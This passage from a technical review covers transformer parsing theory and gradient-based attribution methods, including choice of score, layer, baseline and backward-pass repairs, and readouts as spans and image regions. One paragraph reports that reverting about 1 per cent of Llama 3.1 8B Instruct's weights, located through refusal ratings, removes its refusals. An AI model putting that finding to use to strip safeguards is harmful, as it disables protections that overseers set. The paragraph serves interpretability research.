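### What a transformer needs in order to parse

Later mathematical work has clarified why parsing is hard for transformers. A chart parser works in sequence, because it can fill in the entry for a long phrase only after the entries for the shorter phrases inside it. A transformer takes only as many sequential steps as it has layers, however long the sentence is. In *Context-free Recognition with Transformers*, Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2026) studied what would compensate for this limit on sequential steps. Their task is recognition, deciding whether a grammar can produce a sentence, as the original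 CKY algorithm did.

Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't do this for every context-free grammar at every sentence length. Jerad and colleagues prove that adding looping and padding is enough. Looping applies a block of layers repeatedly, with more repetitions for longer sentences. Padding adds blank tokens after the sentence, and the transformer uses their hidden states as scratch space.

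The proof shortens the chain of steps by cutting trees in the middle instead of building them from the bottom up. Every tree has a node whose removal leaves pieces at most half the original size, so the number of rounds of cutting needed to reach single words grows with the logarithm of sentence length. The shorter chain requires more memory. Cutting out a phrase leaves a tree with a hole in it, which takes four positions to describe: the two ends of the outer span and the two ends of the hole. With N words there are about N⁴ such combinations and about N² ways to cut each one again, which gives N⁶ padding tokens. For 20 words, ignoring constant factors, that is 64 million.

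If a grammar never allows two trees for one sentence, the construction needs far fewer padding tokens, about N³, or 8,000 for 20 words. However, the number of loops then grows with the square of the logarithm of the sentence length. If every rule also adds just one word to a single smaller phrase, N² tokens are enough, or 400 for 20 words, and the number of loops again grows only with the logarithm.

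Jerad and colleagues note that this fits the trouble Khalighinejad and colleagues had with ambiguous grammars. The fit is loose, because the proofs show how much looping and padding is sufficient, not how much is necessary, so an ambiguous grammar might still need little of either. The theory also distinguishes ambiguous grammars from unambiguous ones, which doesn't separate the three random grammars because all of them are ambiguous. The impossibility result concerns sentences of unlimited length, whereas the random grammars' sentences stopped at 30 words, so it doesn't rule out a large enough fixed transformer parsing them all.

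The theory supports layer sharing more than it supports gradients, because the proofs rely on looped blocks, which are sets of shared layers, and need no backward pass. Jerad and colleagues also trained small transformers to recognise six simple languages and reported the best accuracy of five seeds. Looping raised accuracy from 67 to 75 per cent on Boolean formulas written with each operator after its arguments. But it lowered accuracy slightly on the same formulas in ordinary notation, from 80 to 78, and on palindromes, from 68 to 67. Adding a modest amount of padding raised these to 81 and 72. None of these tasks involves predicting a tree, but the results show that extra passes through the same weights can change accuracy by several points, so the missing control for grad decoding matters more.

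*An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues, 2026) avoids looping by limiting the grammar. Phrases can nest only to a fixed depth, and no phrase can contain another of its own kind. For such grammars, the paper constructs a transformer that predicts which words can come next, with a number of layers proportional to the grammar's depth. Lower layers handle small phrases and higher layers handle larger ones, and each grammatical label has its own directions in the hidden states. However, the number of neurons grows with the number of possible tree shapes. This is manageable for a grammar with few shapes, but a 20-word sentence has more than a billion possible binary tree shapes.

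Both results concern what a transformer could do with some setting of its weights, which training may never find. The evidence on trained transformers comes mostly from probes. Jerad and colleagues cite work by Allen-Zhu and Li, who found signs that transformers trained on artificial grammars store partial results for labelled spans and combine them across positions, much as a chart parser does. They also cite Zhao and colleagues, who found that the hidden states contain information the inside-outside algorithm would need. If trained transformers already keep something like a chart in their hidden states, it is less clear what gradients add.

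### Building the algorithm into the network

Grad decoding borrows only the outer form of CKY. Zanzotto, Ranaldi and Satta (2026), in *Neuro-symbolic Syntactic Parsing*, went to the other extreme and designed a network, CYKNN, whose operations are the steps of the algorithm itself (CYK is another name for CKY). It isn't a transformer. It stores the whole chart in one matrix, P, as a sum of terms, each of which is a product of three matrices standing for a start position, a label and an end position. A second matrix, R, holds the grammar's rules for combining labels. One multiplication,

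new entries = P × R × P,

combines neighbouring phrases all over the chart at once. It works because the rule matrix contains inverses of the labels and positions it needs. When a label meets its inverse, the two nearly cancel, and what remains is the label of the larger phrase. When they don't match, the result is close to zero. The cancellations are only approximate, so the network has to clean up the chart after each round.

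The researchers tested CYKNN on a tiny grammar with five rules for combining labels, and measured how well each system reproduced the CYK chart. CYKNN scored 0.775 out of 1 on the full test set when the correct grammar was loaded into its rule matrices before training. Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, scored 0.333 after training on the same 3,000 examples. But CYKNN scored only 0.290 when it started from random rules and had to learn the grammar. So its advantage came from being given the rules, and a conventional CYK program with the same rules would make no mistakes. The language models tested were also small, with at most 27 billion weights, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

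Still, the experiment is a useful contrast to grad decoding, in which the transformer never receives the rules and must learn one particular grammar from parsed sentences. Khalighinejad and colleagues set a goal for future work of building a network that, like CKY, takes both the sentence and the grammar's weights as input. CYKNN is a step in that direction, but its grammar is encoded in its matrices, which have to be set up again for each new grammar.

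### Other networks with gradients as outputs

Researchers have also used gradients of a learned score to produce outputs other than parses, and in two cases they ran fairly close comparisons with direct prediction. Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers*, trained transformers to assign an "energy" to each pairing of a text with a candidate for its next token (lower energy means a better match). To predict a token, the system starts with a random candidate and repeatedly adjusts it to lower the energy. The gradient is with respect to the candidate, not the hidden states, but training again needs a double backward pass. In a comparison with identical training setups, the energy-based model did worse than a standard transformer on text like its training data, with a perplexity of 33.43 against 31.36 (lower is better). It did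 better on three of four other tasks, including one on matching brackets, where it reached 125.3 against 131.5. However, the energy-based model used more computation per prediction because it runs several passes for each one.

Models of molecules are a closer parallel because the correct output is a gradient. The force on an atom is the negative derivative of the energy with respect to the atom's position. In *The dark side of the forces*, Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti (2024) trained one architecture on liquid water to compute forces either by differentiating its predicted energy or by predicting them directly. The average force error (in thousandths of an electronvolt per ångström) was 19.4 with differentiation and 24.8 with direct prediction. When the energy had no training target, like the score in grad decoding, the errors were 18.6 and 24.3. One likely reason, which would also apply to sentences,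 is that the derivative at one atom gathers information from the descriptions of many atoms around it, whereas the direct prediction uses only that atom's own. However, *Learning Smooth and Expressive Interatomic Potentials for Physical Property Prediction* (2025) reports that direct models held the best results on three large benchmarks, and *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) suggests that they benefit from fitting forces and energies separately. Direct models fail in simulations because their forces don't conserve energy, and the water that Bigi and colleagues simulated with them heated up without limit. Differentiating an energy prevents this by building in a law that every correct answer obeys, but grad decoding has no such law.

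## Choosing the score, the layer and the gradient formula for a trained model

Grad decoding learns its score during training. Someone explaining a decision of an already trained model has to choose a score by hand, along with the layer at which to take the gradient and the formula that turns the gradient into contributions. Different choices can highlight different words in the same sentence, sometimes because they measure different things and sometimes because one of them fails.

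### Which number to differentiate

A classifier or language model ends with one number per possible answer, called a logit. Softmax converts the logits f₁, f₂, … into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / (exp(f₁) + exp(f₂) + …)

*Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) shows that the gradient of a single logit can be made anything without changing the model's probabilities. This is a serious objection to using the obvious score, the logit of the answer the model gave. Adding any function g of the input to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of each probability by exp(g), which cancels, so the probabilities stay the same. But the gradient of each logit changes from ∇fᵢ to ∇fᵢ + ∇g.

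Suppose a topic classifier has the logits 3h₁ for "food" and h₁ for "travel". The gradient of the "food" logit with respect to (h₁, h₂) is (3, 0), so h₁ looks like the only influence. Adding 10h₂ to both logits changes this gradient to (3, 10), so h₂ now looks like the main influence, although it has no effect on any probability.

In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) modified the image classifier VGG19. They summed the activations in the top left corner of its last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to every logit. This moved heatmaps computed from the logits to the top left corner, whether the picture showed a football or a dog, but did not move heatmaps computed from the probabilities. Further training would not remove the change, because the added term has no effect on the error that training reduces.

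Two other scores are immune to this shift. In the difference between two logits, g appears once with each sign and cancels. In the example, the difference between "food" and "travel" is 2h₁ with or without the added term, and its gradient is (2, 0). The logarithm of a probability is also safe. Its gradient is

∇ log pᵢ = ∇fᵢ − (p₁∇f₁ + p₂∇f₂ + …)

and because the probabilities add up to 1, the bracket contains exactly one ∇g, which cancels the one in ∇fᵢ.

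The log-probability also has a weakness, because its gradient shrinks as the model becomes confident. With two options, this gradient equals the gradient of the logit difference multiplied by 1 − p. At h₁ = 1, the classifier gives "food" a probability of 0.88, and the log-probability's slope is 0.24. At h₁ = 4, the probability is 0.9997 and the slope is 0.0007, while the slope of the logit difference is still 2. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that random noise from training can easily swamp gradients this small.

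A score that is immune to the shift can still have an unreliable gradient. Srinivas and Fleuret also add a small, rapid ripple, ε sin(mx), to the loss, which is the negative log-probability. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, the ripple changes the loss by at most 0.001 but its slope by as much as 10. The same ripple in one logit would distort the gradient of a logit difference.

These constructions prove that a logit's gradient can mislead, but not that it usually does. Srinivas and Fleuret were puzzled that the logit gradients of ordinary image models look so sensible. They propose that a logit also roughly measures how typical an image is of its class. When they trained a network to improve that measure, its gradients got better at picking out pixels that the classification didn't need, and when they trained one to worsen it, the gradients got worse at this. If this is right, a "dog" logit's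 gradient partly reflects what dog pictures look like rather than why the network preferred "dog" to "cat". They advise against using logit gradients for explanation, but the practical evidence is mixed. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports that methods based on gradients or integrated gradients located the relevant image region better with logits than with probabilities, while another family of heatmaps did better with probabilities.

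A logit difference is usually the best score when there is a natural alternative answer. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* uses the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which a language model should continue with "Mary". Taking the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" isolates the choice between the two names, because evidence that a name comes next raises both logits about equally and cancels out. But for studying why the model produced a name at all, a better score is the log-probability of "Mary", or the logit difference between "Mary" and a word that isn't a name.

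Whether a chat model refuses a request depends on its whole reply, so a natural score is another model's rating of that reply. But ordinary backpropagation can't pass through the discrete choice of each word in the reply. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) instead used reinforcement learning, which estimates from sampled replies how to improve a rating. It used a judge model's refusal ratings to learn which weights of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct cause refusals. Returning 1 per cent of the weights to their values before chat training was enough to remove refusals while the model kept its other abilities. The method learns a mask over weights, so it isn't a gradient readout, but it shows that a rating can serve as the score.

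### Which layer to read

The gradient at a hidden state depends on how the layers above it use that state, so the choice of layer can change which words appear most important.

Nanda ran GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer language model, on a version of the example sentence in which Mary gives the bag, then replaced hidden states one at a time with those from the original version. In early layers, the answer changed when he replaced the hidden state at the name just before "gave", the only word that differs between the versions. Over layers 7 and 8, this effect moved to the last word, "to", where it stayed. So an accurate readout would highlight the name at layer 3 but "to" at layer 10, because the information about the name had moved there.

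A next-word prediction uses only the last token's final hidden state, so at the last layer the gradient at every other token is zero. The starting vectors are easy to interpret because each belongs to one token, but the gradient has to pass back through every layer to reach them.

Hou and Castanon (2023), in *Decoding Layer Saliency in Language Transformers*, tried to use the later layers while keeping the connection to the input words. They drew on a survey of BERT studies, which concluded that the early layers hold most information about word order, the middle layers about syntax, and the last layers about the task. A gradient taken at a middle layer should therefore ignore earlier processing that has little to do with the decision. However, the middle-layer state at "with" may already contain mostly information about "jam".

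Their method uses the output layer that the model had during pretraining, when it learned to fill in missing words. This layer turns a hidden state into a probability for every word in the vocabulary. Hou and Castanon apply it to the hidden states of a middle layer and keep only the probabilities of words that occur in the sentence. They then compute gradient × activation at each position, using the logit of the predicted class as the score, and share it out among the words:

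importance of word w = sum over positions i of (probability of w at i) × (gradient × activation at i)

Negative totals are set to zero. Suppose gradient × activation is 0.5 at "bread", 2 at "with" and 1 at "jam", so the position of "with" has the highest value. Suppose also that the output layer gives the state at "with" a probability of 0.6 for "with" and 0.3 for "jam", and gives each of the other two states a probability of 0.9 for its own word. Multiplying each position's value by these probabilities and adding the results for each word gives "jam" the highest total, 0.3 × 2 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5, compared with 1.2 for "with" and 0.45 for "bread".

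The method relies on a conjecture, that an output layer trained on the last layer's states also works on earlier ones. Hou and Castanon tested the results on RoBERTa-base, a 12-layer relative of BERT, with two tasks: judging whether sentences from film reviews are positive (SST-2) and sorting news into four topics (AG News). They revealed the words of a hidden text from most to least important, or hid the words of a visible text in the same order, and tracked the model's accuracy. A good ranking gives high accuracy in the first test and low accuracy in the second. The figures are areas under the accuracy curves:

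| Method | SST-2, revealing | SST-2, hiding | AG News, revealing | AG News, hiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.748 | 0.770 | 0.829 | 0.841 |
| Gradient × activation at the starting vectors | 0.797 | 0.713 | 0.853 | 0.804 |
| Decoded, best layer (7 for SST-2, 6 for AG News) | 0.867 | 0.609 | 0.895 | 0.739 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.804 | 0.756 | 0.897 | 0.661 |

The middle layers clearly beat the starting vectors. On SST-2 the best four were layers 5 to 8, and on AG News the best three were 6, 8 and 9. The comparison with integrated gradients is less clear, because on SST-2 that method was applied to a larger model, and on AG News it did better than the decoded readout. The best layer differed between the tasks, and Hou and Castanon picked it from the same results they report, which slightly overstates how well it does. With the plain gradient instead of gradient × activation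 on AG News, only one of the three layers they tried, layer 6, beat the starting vectors on both tests.

They also listed the 50 most important words for each news topic. With the layer 6 readout, the lists for "World" and "Sports" had no words in common. The lists shared 20 words with a much slower method, which adds words to a baseline in random order and measures how the prediction changes after each addition. The shared words included "Reuters" and "yesterday". The later layers seem to leave out words that matter for the form of a news story but not for its topic. But the model may actually use "Reuters" as a clue, in which case a list without it is tidier but less accurate.

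For a new model, it makes sense to compare several layers, starting in the middle, and to choose among them using texts set aside from the start. In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) traced the word "Arctic" in the Phi-1.5 language model's answer to "The ice bear lives in the". Apart from the first three layers, they found most of the relevant neurons in the middle ones. One of them, in layer 17, responded to texts about cold. When the researchers switched it off and amplified a neuron associated with sweets, the model's answer placed the bears in a candy store.

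### Comparing with zero or with a second input

Write S for the score, h for the hidden state and ∇S(h) for the gradient at that state. The raw gradient, ∇S(h), gives only sensitivity. Gradient × activation is

h · ∇S(h)

where the dot means multiplying entry by entry and adding up. It estimates how much the score would fall if the state were replaced with zeros.

A state of all zeros usually has no special meaning, yet the choice of zero point affects the result of gradient × input. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two networks that give identical outputs for handwritten digits, one taking pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. Their raw gradients match, but gradient × input gives different maps for the same digit because a black pixel is 0 in one coding and −1 in the other.

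A better comparison is often a state from a second, similar text. If h′ is the state at the same place in that text, then

(h′ − h) · ∇S(h)

estimates the change in the score from replacing h with h′. Nanda calls this attribution patching, because it approximates activation patching, in which one actually makes the replacement and reruns the model. One backward pass gives the estimate for every state in the network.

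The second text determines which states the readout can identify. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) use the example "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Comparing it with "The Louvre is in" picks out the states that carry information about the landmark, while comparing it with the same sentence in Italian picks out those that carry information about the language. States that are the same in both runs get a contribution of exactly zero, even if the model's output depends heavily on them.

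The readout also depends on which of the two texts the gradient is taken at. Suppose two parts of the network, a and b, are both 1 for the original text and 0 for the other. If the answer needs both parts, the score behaves like a × b. At the original text, the slope is 1 for each part, so the readout finds both. At the other text, both slopes are 0, because raising one part alone doesn't change the score, and the readout finds neither. If either part is enough, the score behaves like a + b − ab. The slopes are then 0 at the original text and 1 at the other, so the readout finds both parts only at the other text. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the same pattern for actual replacements. The second case occurs in language models, where backup components take over when the main one fails. Taking the gradient at both texts covers both cases.

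Attribution patching is still a straight-line estimate, so it is reliable only for small changes. Nanda found that it works decently for the output of a single attention head (one of several attention units in a layer) but badly for a whole hidden state. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) identified two ways it misses components that matter and proposed a correction for each.

### Averaging the gradient along a path

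One way for the straight-line estimate to fail is saturation, where the score has stopped responding to something that it depends on. The simplest example is

f(x) = min(x, 1)

which rises with x up to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is 0. The raw gradient, gradient × activation and attribution patching towards 0 all therefore give x no importance. But lowering x from 2 to 0 would reduce f from 1 to 0, so the true change is 1.

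Integrated gradients repairs this by averaging the gradient along the straight line from a baseline h′ to the actual state h:

(h − h′) · (average of ∇S at points between h′ and h)

With a baseline of 0, divide the path from 0 to 2 into four equal steps and take the slope at the middle of each:

| x | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| slope | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, the true change. Some implementations instead take the slope at the end of each step. Here one of those points is x = 1, at the bend, so the result is 0.5 or 1 depending on which slope the software returns there. Using more steps reduces such errors.

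With enough steps, the contributions of all the entries add up to the difference in score between the actual state and the baseline. This also removes the double counting for the score h₁ × h₂ at the state (2, 1), where gradient × activation gave each entry a contribution of 2 although the total score was 2. On the path from zero, the average gradient is (0.5, 1), so each entry contributes 1.

The answer still depends on the baseline. If it were 1.5 instead of 0, the contribution would correctly be zero, because the score is flat from 1.5 to 2. In a transformer, one must also choose what to move along the line. One can mix the hidden states themselves, or mix the starting vectors of two texts and let the network compute the hidden states, as Arora and colleagues do. In the second version, the hidden states generally don't move in a straight line, so their contributions need not add up to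 the change in the score. Both versions also run the network on mixtures that no real text would produce.

### Changing the backward pass

A cheaper repair is to keep a single backward pass but change the derivatives of the operations that cause trouble. The result has the form

h · ∇̃S(h)

where ∇̃S is the gradient computed with the altered derivatives, as *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) writes it. This is no longer the slope of the score. The changes come mostly from layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the output and hands it back layer by layer, ideally so that the contributions at each layer add up to the same total. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) identifies attention heads and layer normalisation as the main reasons why ordinary gradients break down in transformers.

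**Layer normalisation** rescales a hidden state to a standard size. Doubling the state therefore leaves the output almost unchanged, and the contributions of its entries sum to nearly zero even if the state determines the answer. Achtibat and colleagues note that over 99 per cent of the total disappears this way at typical settings. Treating the number the network divides by as a constant during the backward pass fixes this.

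Gradient × activation can double count a state that feeds both factors of a **product**. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from attention, which multiplies a query by a key that can both depend on the same state. If the state is 3, the query is 4 × 3 = 12 and the key is 5 × 3 = 15, their product is 180. The gradient is 4 × 15 + 12 × 5 = 120, so gradient × activation is 360, twice the true change from setting the state to zero. Halving the gradient gives the right answer. But if the state had fed only the query, gradient × activation would have given the correct 180, and halving would have made it wrong. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that the correction is too coarse for components that affect one factor more than the other.

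**Activation functions**, the nonlinear functions inside the feed-forward layers, cause saturation. AttnLRP replaces their slope with the output divided by the input. For min(x, 1) at x = 2, the slope is 0, but the output divided by the input is 1/2, and multiplying by x gives 1. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero also gives 1, but takes extra steps. The two methods agree here because, for a function of one variable that is zero at zero, the output divided by the input equals the average slope between zero and the input.

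**The softmax in attention** is the hardest case. It turns attention scores into weights that add up to 1, so raising one token's weight lowers the others. Write aⱼ for token j's attention score, sⱼ for its weight and gⱼ for the slope of the final score with respect to that weight. Edin and colleagues derive

∂S/∂aⱼ = sⱼ × (sum over other tokens k of sₖ × (gⱼ − gₖ))

If two tokens carry the same information and share nearly all the weight, gⱼ and gₖ are equal for that pair and the sum is close to zero. Lowering one token's attention score only shifts weight to the other. Lowering both would change the answer, but the gradient doesn't reflect this. Edin and colleagues found such cases in every input they examined, with an average of 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset.

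Their method, GIM, recomputes the softmax for the backward pass at a higher temperature, which evens out the weights. At the temperature they use, weights of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 become about 0.45, 0.45 and 0.09. The third token, which carries different information, then counts for more, and the gradient no longer nearly vanishes. This approximates the effect of changing several attention scores together, so it is the wrong quantity for studying a change to just one. The softmax change also seems to matter less than the other repairs. In tests of Llama 3.2 1B on yes-or-no questions, GIM scored 0.69 on a measure of faithfulness where higher is better. It scored 0.68 without the softmax change, 0.45 without the halving, and 0.36 without the layer normalisation repair.

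AttnLRP, GIM and a third method, RelP, combine these repairs differently:

| Operation | AttnLRP | RelP | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | constant divisor | constant divisor | constant divisor |
| Products | halved | halved in feed-forward steps | halved |
| Activation functions | output ÷ input | output ÷ input | ordinary slope |
| Softmax in attention | ordinary slope | constant attention weights | slope at a higher temperature |

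Holding the attention weights constant is simple and stable, but the readout leaves out everything that influenced where the model attended. *Revisiting LRP* points out that existing rules for transformers also lose part of the total relevance, because they ignore how the network encodes word positions.

RelP puts the altered gradient into the attribution patching formula, giving (h′ − h) · ∇̃S(h). In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) compared this estimate with actual replacements on 100 pairs of sentences like the one about John and Mary. For the outputs of feed-forward steps in GPT-2 Large, ordinary attribution patching had a correlation of 0.006 with the true effects, while RelP reached 0.956. RelP also clearly improved on attribution patching for whole hidden states, where Nanda had found the ordinary estimate poor. The gains for attention outputs were smaller. On subject–verb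 agreement, RelP did about as well as integrated gradients with ten steps. However, RelP needs rules chosen to suit each architecture, whereas the ordinary gradient works on any differentiable network. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested only models of up to 7 billion weights, on tasks with a one-word answer and a ready-made second sentence.

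## Turning gradients into spans, links and regions

For a four-word phrase in BERT-large, gradient × activation gives 4 × 24 × 1,024 = 98,304 numbers. Someone who wants to know which words mattered, or how they connect, needs a short list of spans or links. Grad decoding trains an output network to produce this list. Fixed rules can produce one without training. They reduce each vector to one number, score tokens or pairs of tokens, keep the scores above a threshold, and repair the result if it isn't a valid structure. People can then compare the result with human labels.

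### From vectors to a discrete answer

The usual ways to reduce a vector to a single number are to add up the entries of gradient × activation or to take the length of the gradient. The sum keeps the sign but lets entries cancel. For example, the entries of (3, −3) add up to 0, but the vector's length is about 4.2, so a token can appear to matter under one method and not the other.

Take the phrase "bread with fresh jam", with one token per word. Suppose that a topic classifier's score for "food" gives "bread" 1.0, "with" 0.3, "fresh" 0.45 and "jam" 0.9. If neighbouring tokens above the threshold merge into one span, the result depends heavily on the threshold:

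| Threshold | Spans |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | "bread" and "jam" |
| 0.4 | "bread" and "fresh jam" |
| 0.2 | "bread with fresh jam" |

The noun phrase "fresh jam" is selected only at a threshold of 0.4, and the gradients give no reason to choose that value. The threshold has to come from a convention or from labelled examples.

Finding links between tokens requires a score for each pair, but a backward pass to the hidden states gives one vector per token. Pair scores can come from attention weights, which have an entry for every pair, or from the effect of one token on the model's output at another. Suppose the six pairs in "bread with fresh jam" have these scores: with–jam 0.8, fresh–jam 0.7, bread–jam 0.65, bread–with 0.6, with–fresh 0.2 and bread–fresh 0.1. Suppose also that a linguist would link bread–with, with–jam and fresh–jam.

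| Rule | Links kept | A tree? | F1 against the linguist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.5 | with–jam, fresh–jam, bread–jam, bread–with | no, it has a loop | 0.86 |
| Threshold 0.68 | with–jam, fresh–jam | no, "bread" is left out | 0.80 |
| Maximum spanning tree | with–jam, fresh–jam, bread–jam | yes | 0.67 |

A maximum spanning tree is the set of links with the highest total score that connects every token without a loop. A greedy algorithm finds it by going through the links from strongest to weakest and keeping each one unless it would close a loop. For directed links, the Chu–Liu–Edmonds algorithm finds the equivalent tree. For phrases, a chart parser can use span scores as log potentials and find the highest-scoring parse, which guarantees that the phrases nest.

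In the example, requiring a tree lowers the F1 score because the rule has to break the loop and drops the correct link. Such a rule returns a tree even when the scores are random, so a fair comparison includes a trivial tree, such as one that links each word to the next. In this example, that tree also scores 0.67.

### Translation errors from a quality score

Spans are the simplest case, because they need only one score per token. COMET and UniTE are neural networks that rate a whole translation with one number. *The Inside Story* (Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2023) tested whether that number can be traced to the words that are wrong. The test used about 47,000 translations, from English into German and Russian and from Chinese into English, in which experts had marked the error spans.

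One of their token scores is the length of the quality rating's gradient at the word's starting vector. Another uses the gradient at the value vectors, which hold the content that attention passes from one token to another, and multiplies its length by the attention weight. Both use true gradients, taken at the inputs in one case and inside the attention step in the other. These are the averages for UniTE when it sees both the source sentence and a human reference translation:

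| Token score | AUC | Recall@K |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 0.606 | 0.257 |
| Similarity to source and reference words | 0.646 | 0.309 |
| Attention weight | 0.659 | 0.342 |
| Attention weight × gradient length | 0.693 | 0.351 |

AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen error word scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing gives 0.5. Recall@K is the fraction of a translation's K error words that are among its K highest-scoring words.

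The gradient alone does worst. Multiplying it by attention gives the best result, but attention alone finds nearly as many of the errors. For COMET, which processes the sentences separately, similarity to the reference words does best, with an AUC of 0.679 and a recall of 0.352. The attention scores combine the five best heads, and finding those heads takes some labelled examples.

Neither measure tests the threshold. Recall@K takes the number of error words from the experts' marks, which are not available for a new translation, and it doesn't require the chosen words to form spans. The figures therefore show how well the scores rank words, but a complete span finder would also have to decide how far down the ranking to go. Some later metrics, such as xCOMET, are trained to mark error spans directly.

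Rei and colleagues also planted serious errors in correct translations. The readouts found these more easily, especially invented content, but COMET's readout did poorly on negation, names and numbers. The researchers suspect that such errors barely affect COMET's score, because encoding the sentences separately may give two different numbers similar representations. If so, the readout disagrees with the experts because it reflects COMET accurately, not because it is faulty.

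### Regions of an image

A region is the two-dimensional counterpart of a span. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token, so a 224 × 224 pixel image with 16 × 16 pixel patches gives 14 × 14 = 196 tokens. Arranging one number per patch in the original grid makes a heatmap, and applying a threshold to the heatmap gives a region.

Grad-CAM, from 2017, is the most familiar way to get the numbers. It takes a true gradient, which in its transformer version is usually with respect to the hidden states. For each entry k of the hidden state, it averages the gradient over all patches to get a weight wₖ, and then computes

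value of patch i = max(0, sum over k of wₖ × hᵢₖ)

where hᵢₖ is entry k of patch i's hidden state. Gradient × activation would use each patch's own gradient. Suppose two patches both have the state (2, 0), but the score's gradient is (0, 0) at one and (4, 0) at the other. Gradient × activation gives them 0 and 8. Grad-CAM averages the gradients to (2, 0) and gives both patches 4, so it highlights a patch to which the score doesn't respond, merely because it resembles one to which the score does. This can help fill in a whole dog, but it makes the map a less accurate account of the decision.

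Grad-CAM was designed for convolutional networks, many of which end by averaging over all positions. In those networks, as in grad decoding, the gradients at the last layer are the same at every position, so averaging them loses nothing. In a transformer the gradients differ between positions, and the user must also choose which vectors to use. If the classifier uses only a special classification token, every patch has a gradient of zero at the output of the last layer, so a map computed there is blank. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or close relatives to these models, and found that most don't fully describe how they adapted it.

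*LeGrad* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2024) instead differentiates with respect to attention weights. It scores each layer separately by averaging the layer's hidden states and comparing the average with a description such as "a photo of a dog". It then takes the gradient of each score with respect to that layer's attention weights, sets negative values to zero, and averages over attention heads and over the tokens that receive information. After averaging over layers, it rescales the map to run from 0 to 1 and keeps everything above 0.5. The rescaling always gives the top patch a value of 1, so the method returns a region even if the picture contains no dog.

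To compare regions with human outlines, researchers use intersection over union, the area that both cover divided by the area that either covers. Its average over categories is the mIoU. Mean average precision (mAP) measures how well the heatmap ranks pixels and needs no threshold. A standard test uses 4,276 outlined images from the ImageNet collection:

| Method | What it reads | mIoU | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
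| Grad-CAM | gradient at hidden states | 44.50 | 70.30 |
| TextSpan | similarity to a text, no gradient | 40.26 | 81.4 |
| LeGrad | gradient at attention weights | 58.66 | 82.49 |
| ConceptAttention | similarity to a concept, no gradient | 71.04 | 90.45 |

Bousselham and colleagues ran the first three methods on the same CLIP model, which matches images with text. LeGrad beats TextSpan by 18 points of mIoU but by only 1 point of mAP. Most of the mIoU lead therefore probably comes from where the 0.5 cut-off falls in each map rather than from a better ranking of pixels.

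*ConceptAttention* (2025) is ahead on both measures. It compares an image generator's attention outputs at each patch with a vector for a concept such as "dog". The ConceptAttention figures above come from *RefAM* (2025), which reports a still better result for its own method, also without gradients. Thresholds differ here too, since *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) describes a version of this benchmark that thresholds each map at its own mean. But mAP doesn't depend on the threshold, so a better threshold alone wouldn't put LeGrad ahead. The image generator may represent object boundaries better than CLIP.

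Labelling each patch separately often leaves holes in an object. *MAVISEG* (Chakraborty, Che and colleagues, 2026) fixes this with a softer rule than a spanning tree. It passes part of each patch's score to patches with similar hidden states, repeats this several times, then chooses labels. Combined with averaging over several steps of image generation and comparing patches with typical examples of each concept, this raised ConceptAttention's mIoU by an average of 4.0 points across six benchmarks. Sharing scores this way requires only the scores and hidden states, so it could also clean up a gradient map.

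Gradient methods have also improved. *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers* (Buratti, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) presents GradSkip, which combines true gradients at the output of every layer with attention weights. On ADE20K, a collection of everyday scenes, GradSkip reached an mIoU of 0.371, compared with 0.241 for the next best of the ten other methods. A recent relative of Grad-CAM scored only 0.104 because it also marked large areas of background, although its pixel accuracy was almost as high as GradSkip's (0.803 against 0.815). The comparison did not include LeGrad.

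GradSkip has a threshold inside the method as well as at the end. It ignores attention heads whose gradient-weighted attention is less than a quarter of the strongest head's. In a test that inserts and deletes pixels in order of importance, changing this fraction had a large effect:

| Fraction of the strongest head required | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score (higher is better) | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.32 |

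The best competing method scored 0.43 on this test, so GradSkip leads at only one of the five settings. Buratti and colleagues tuned the competing methods too, but they chose the fraction using the ImageNet validation set, from which they also drew their test images.

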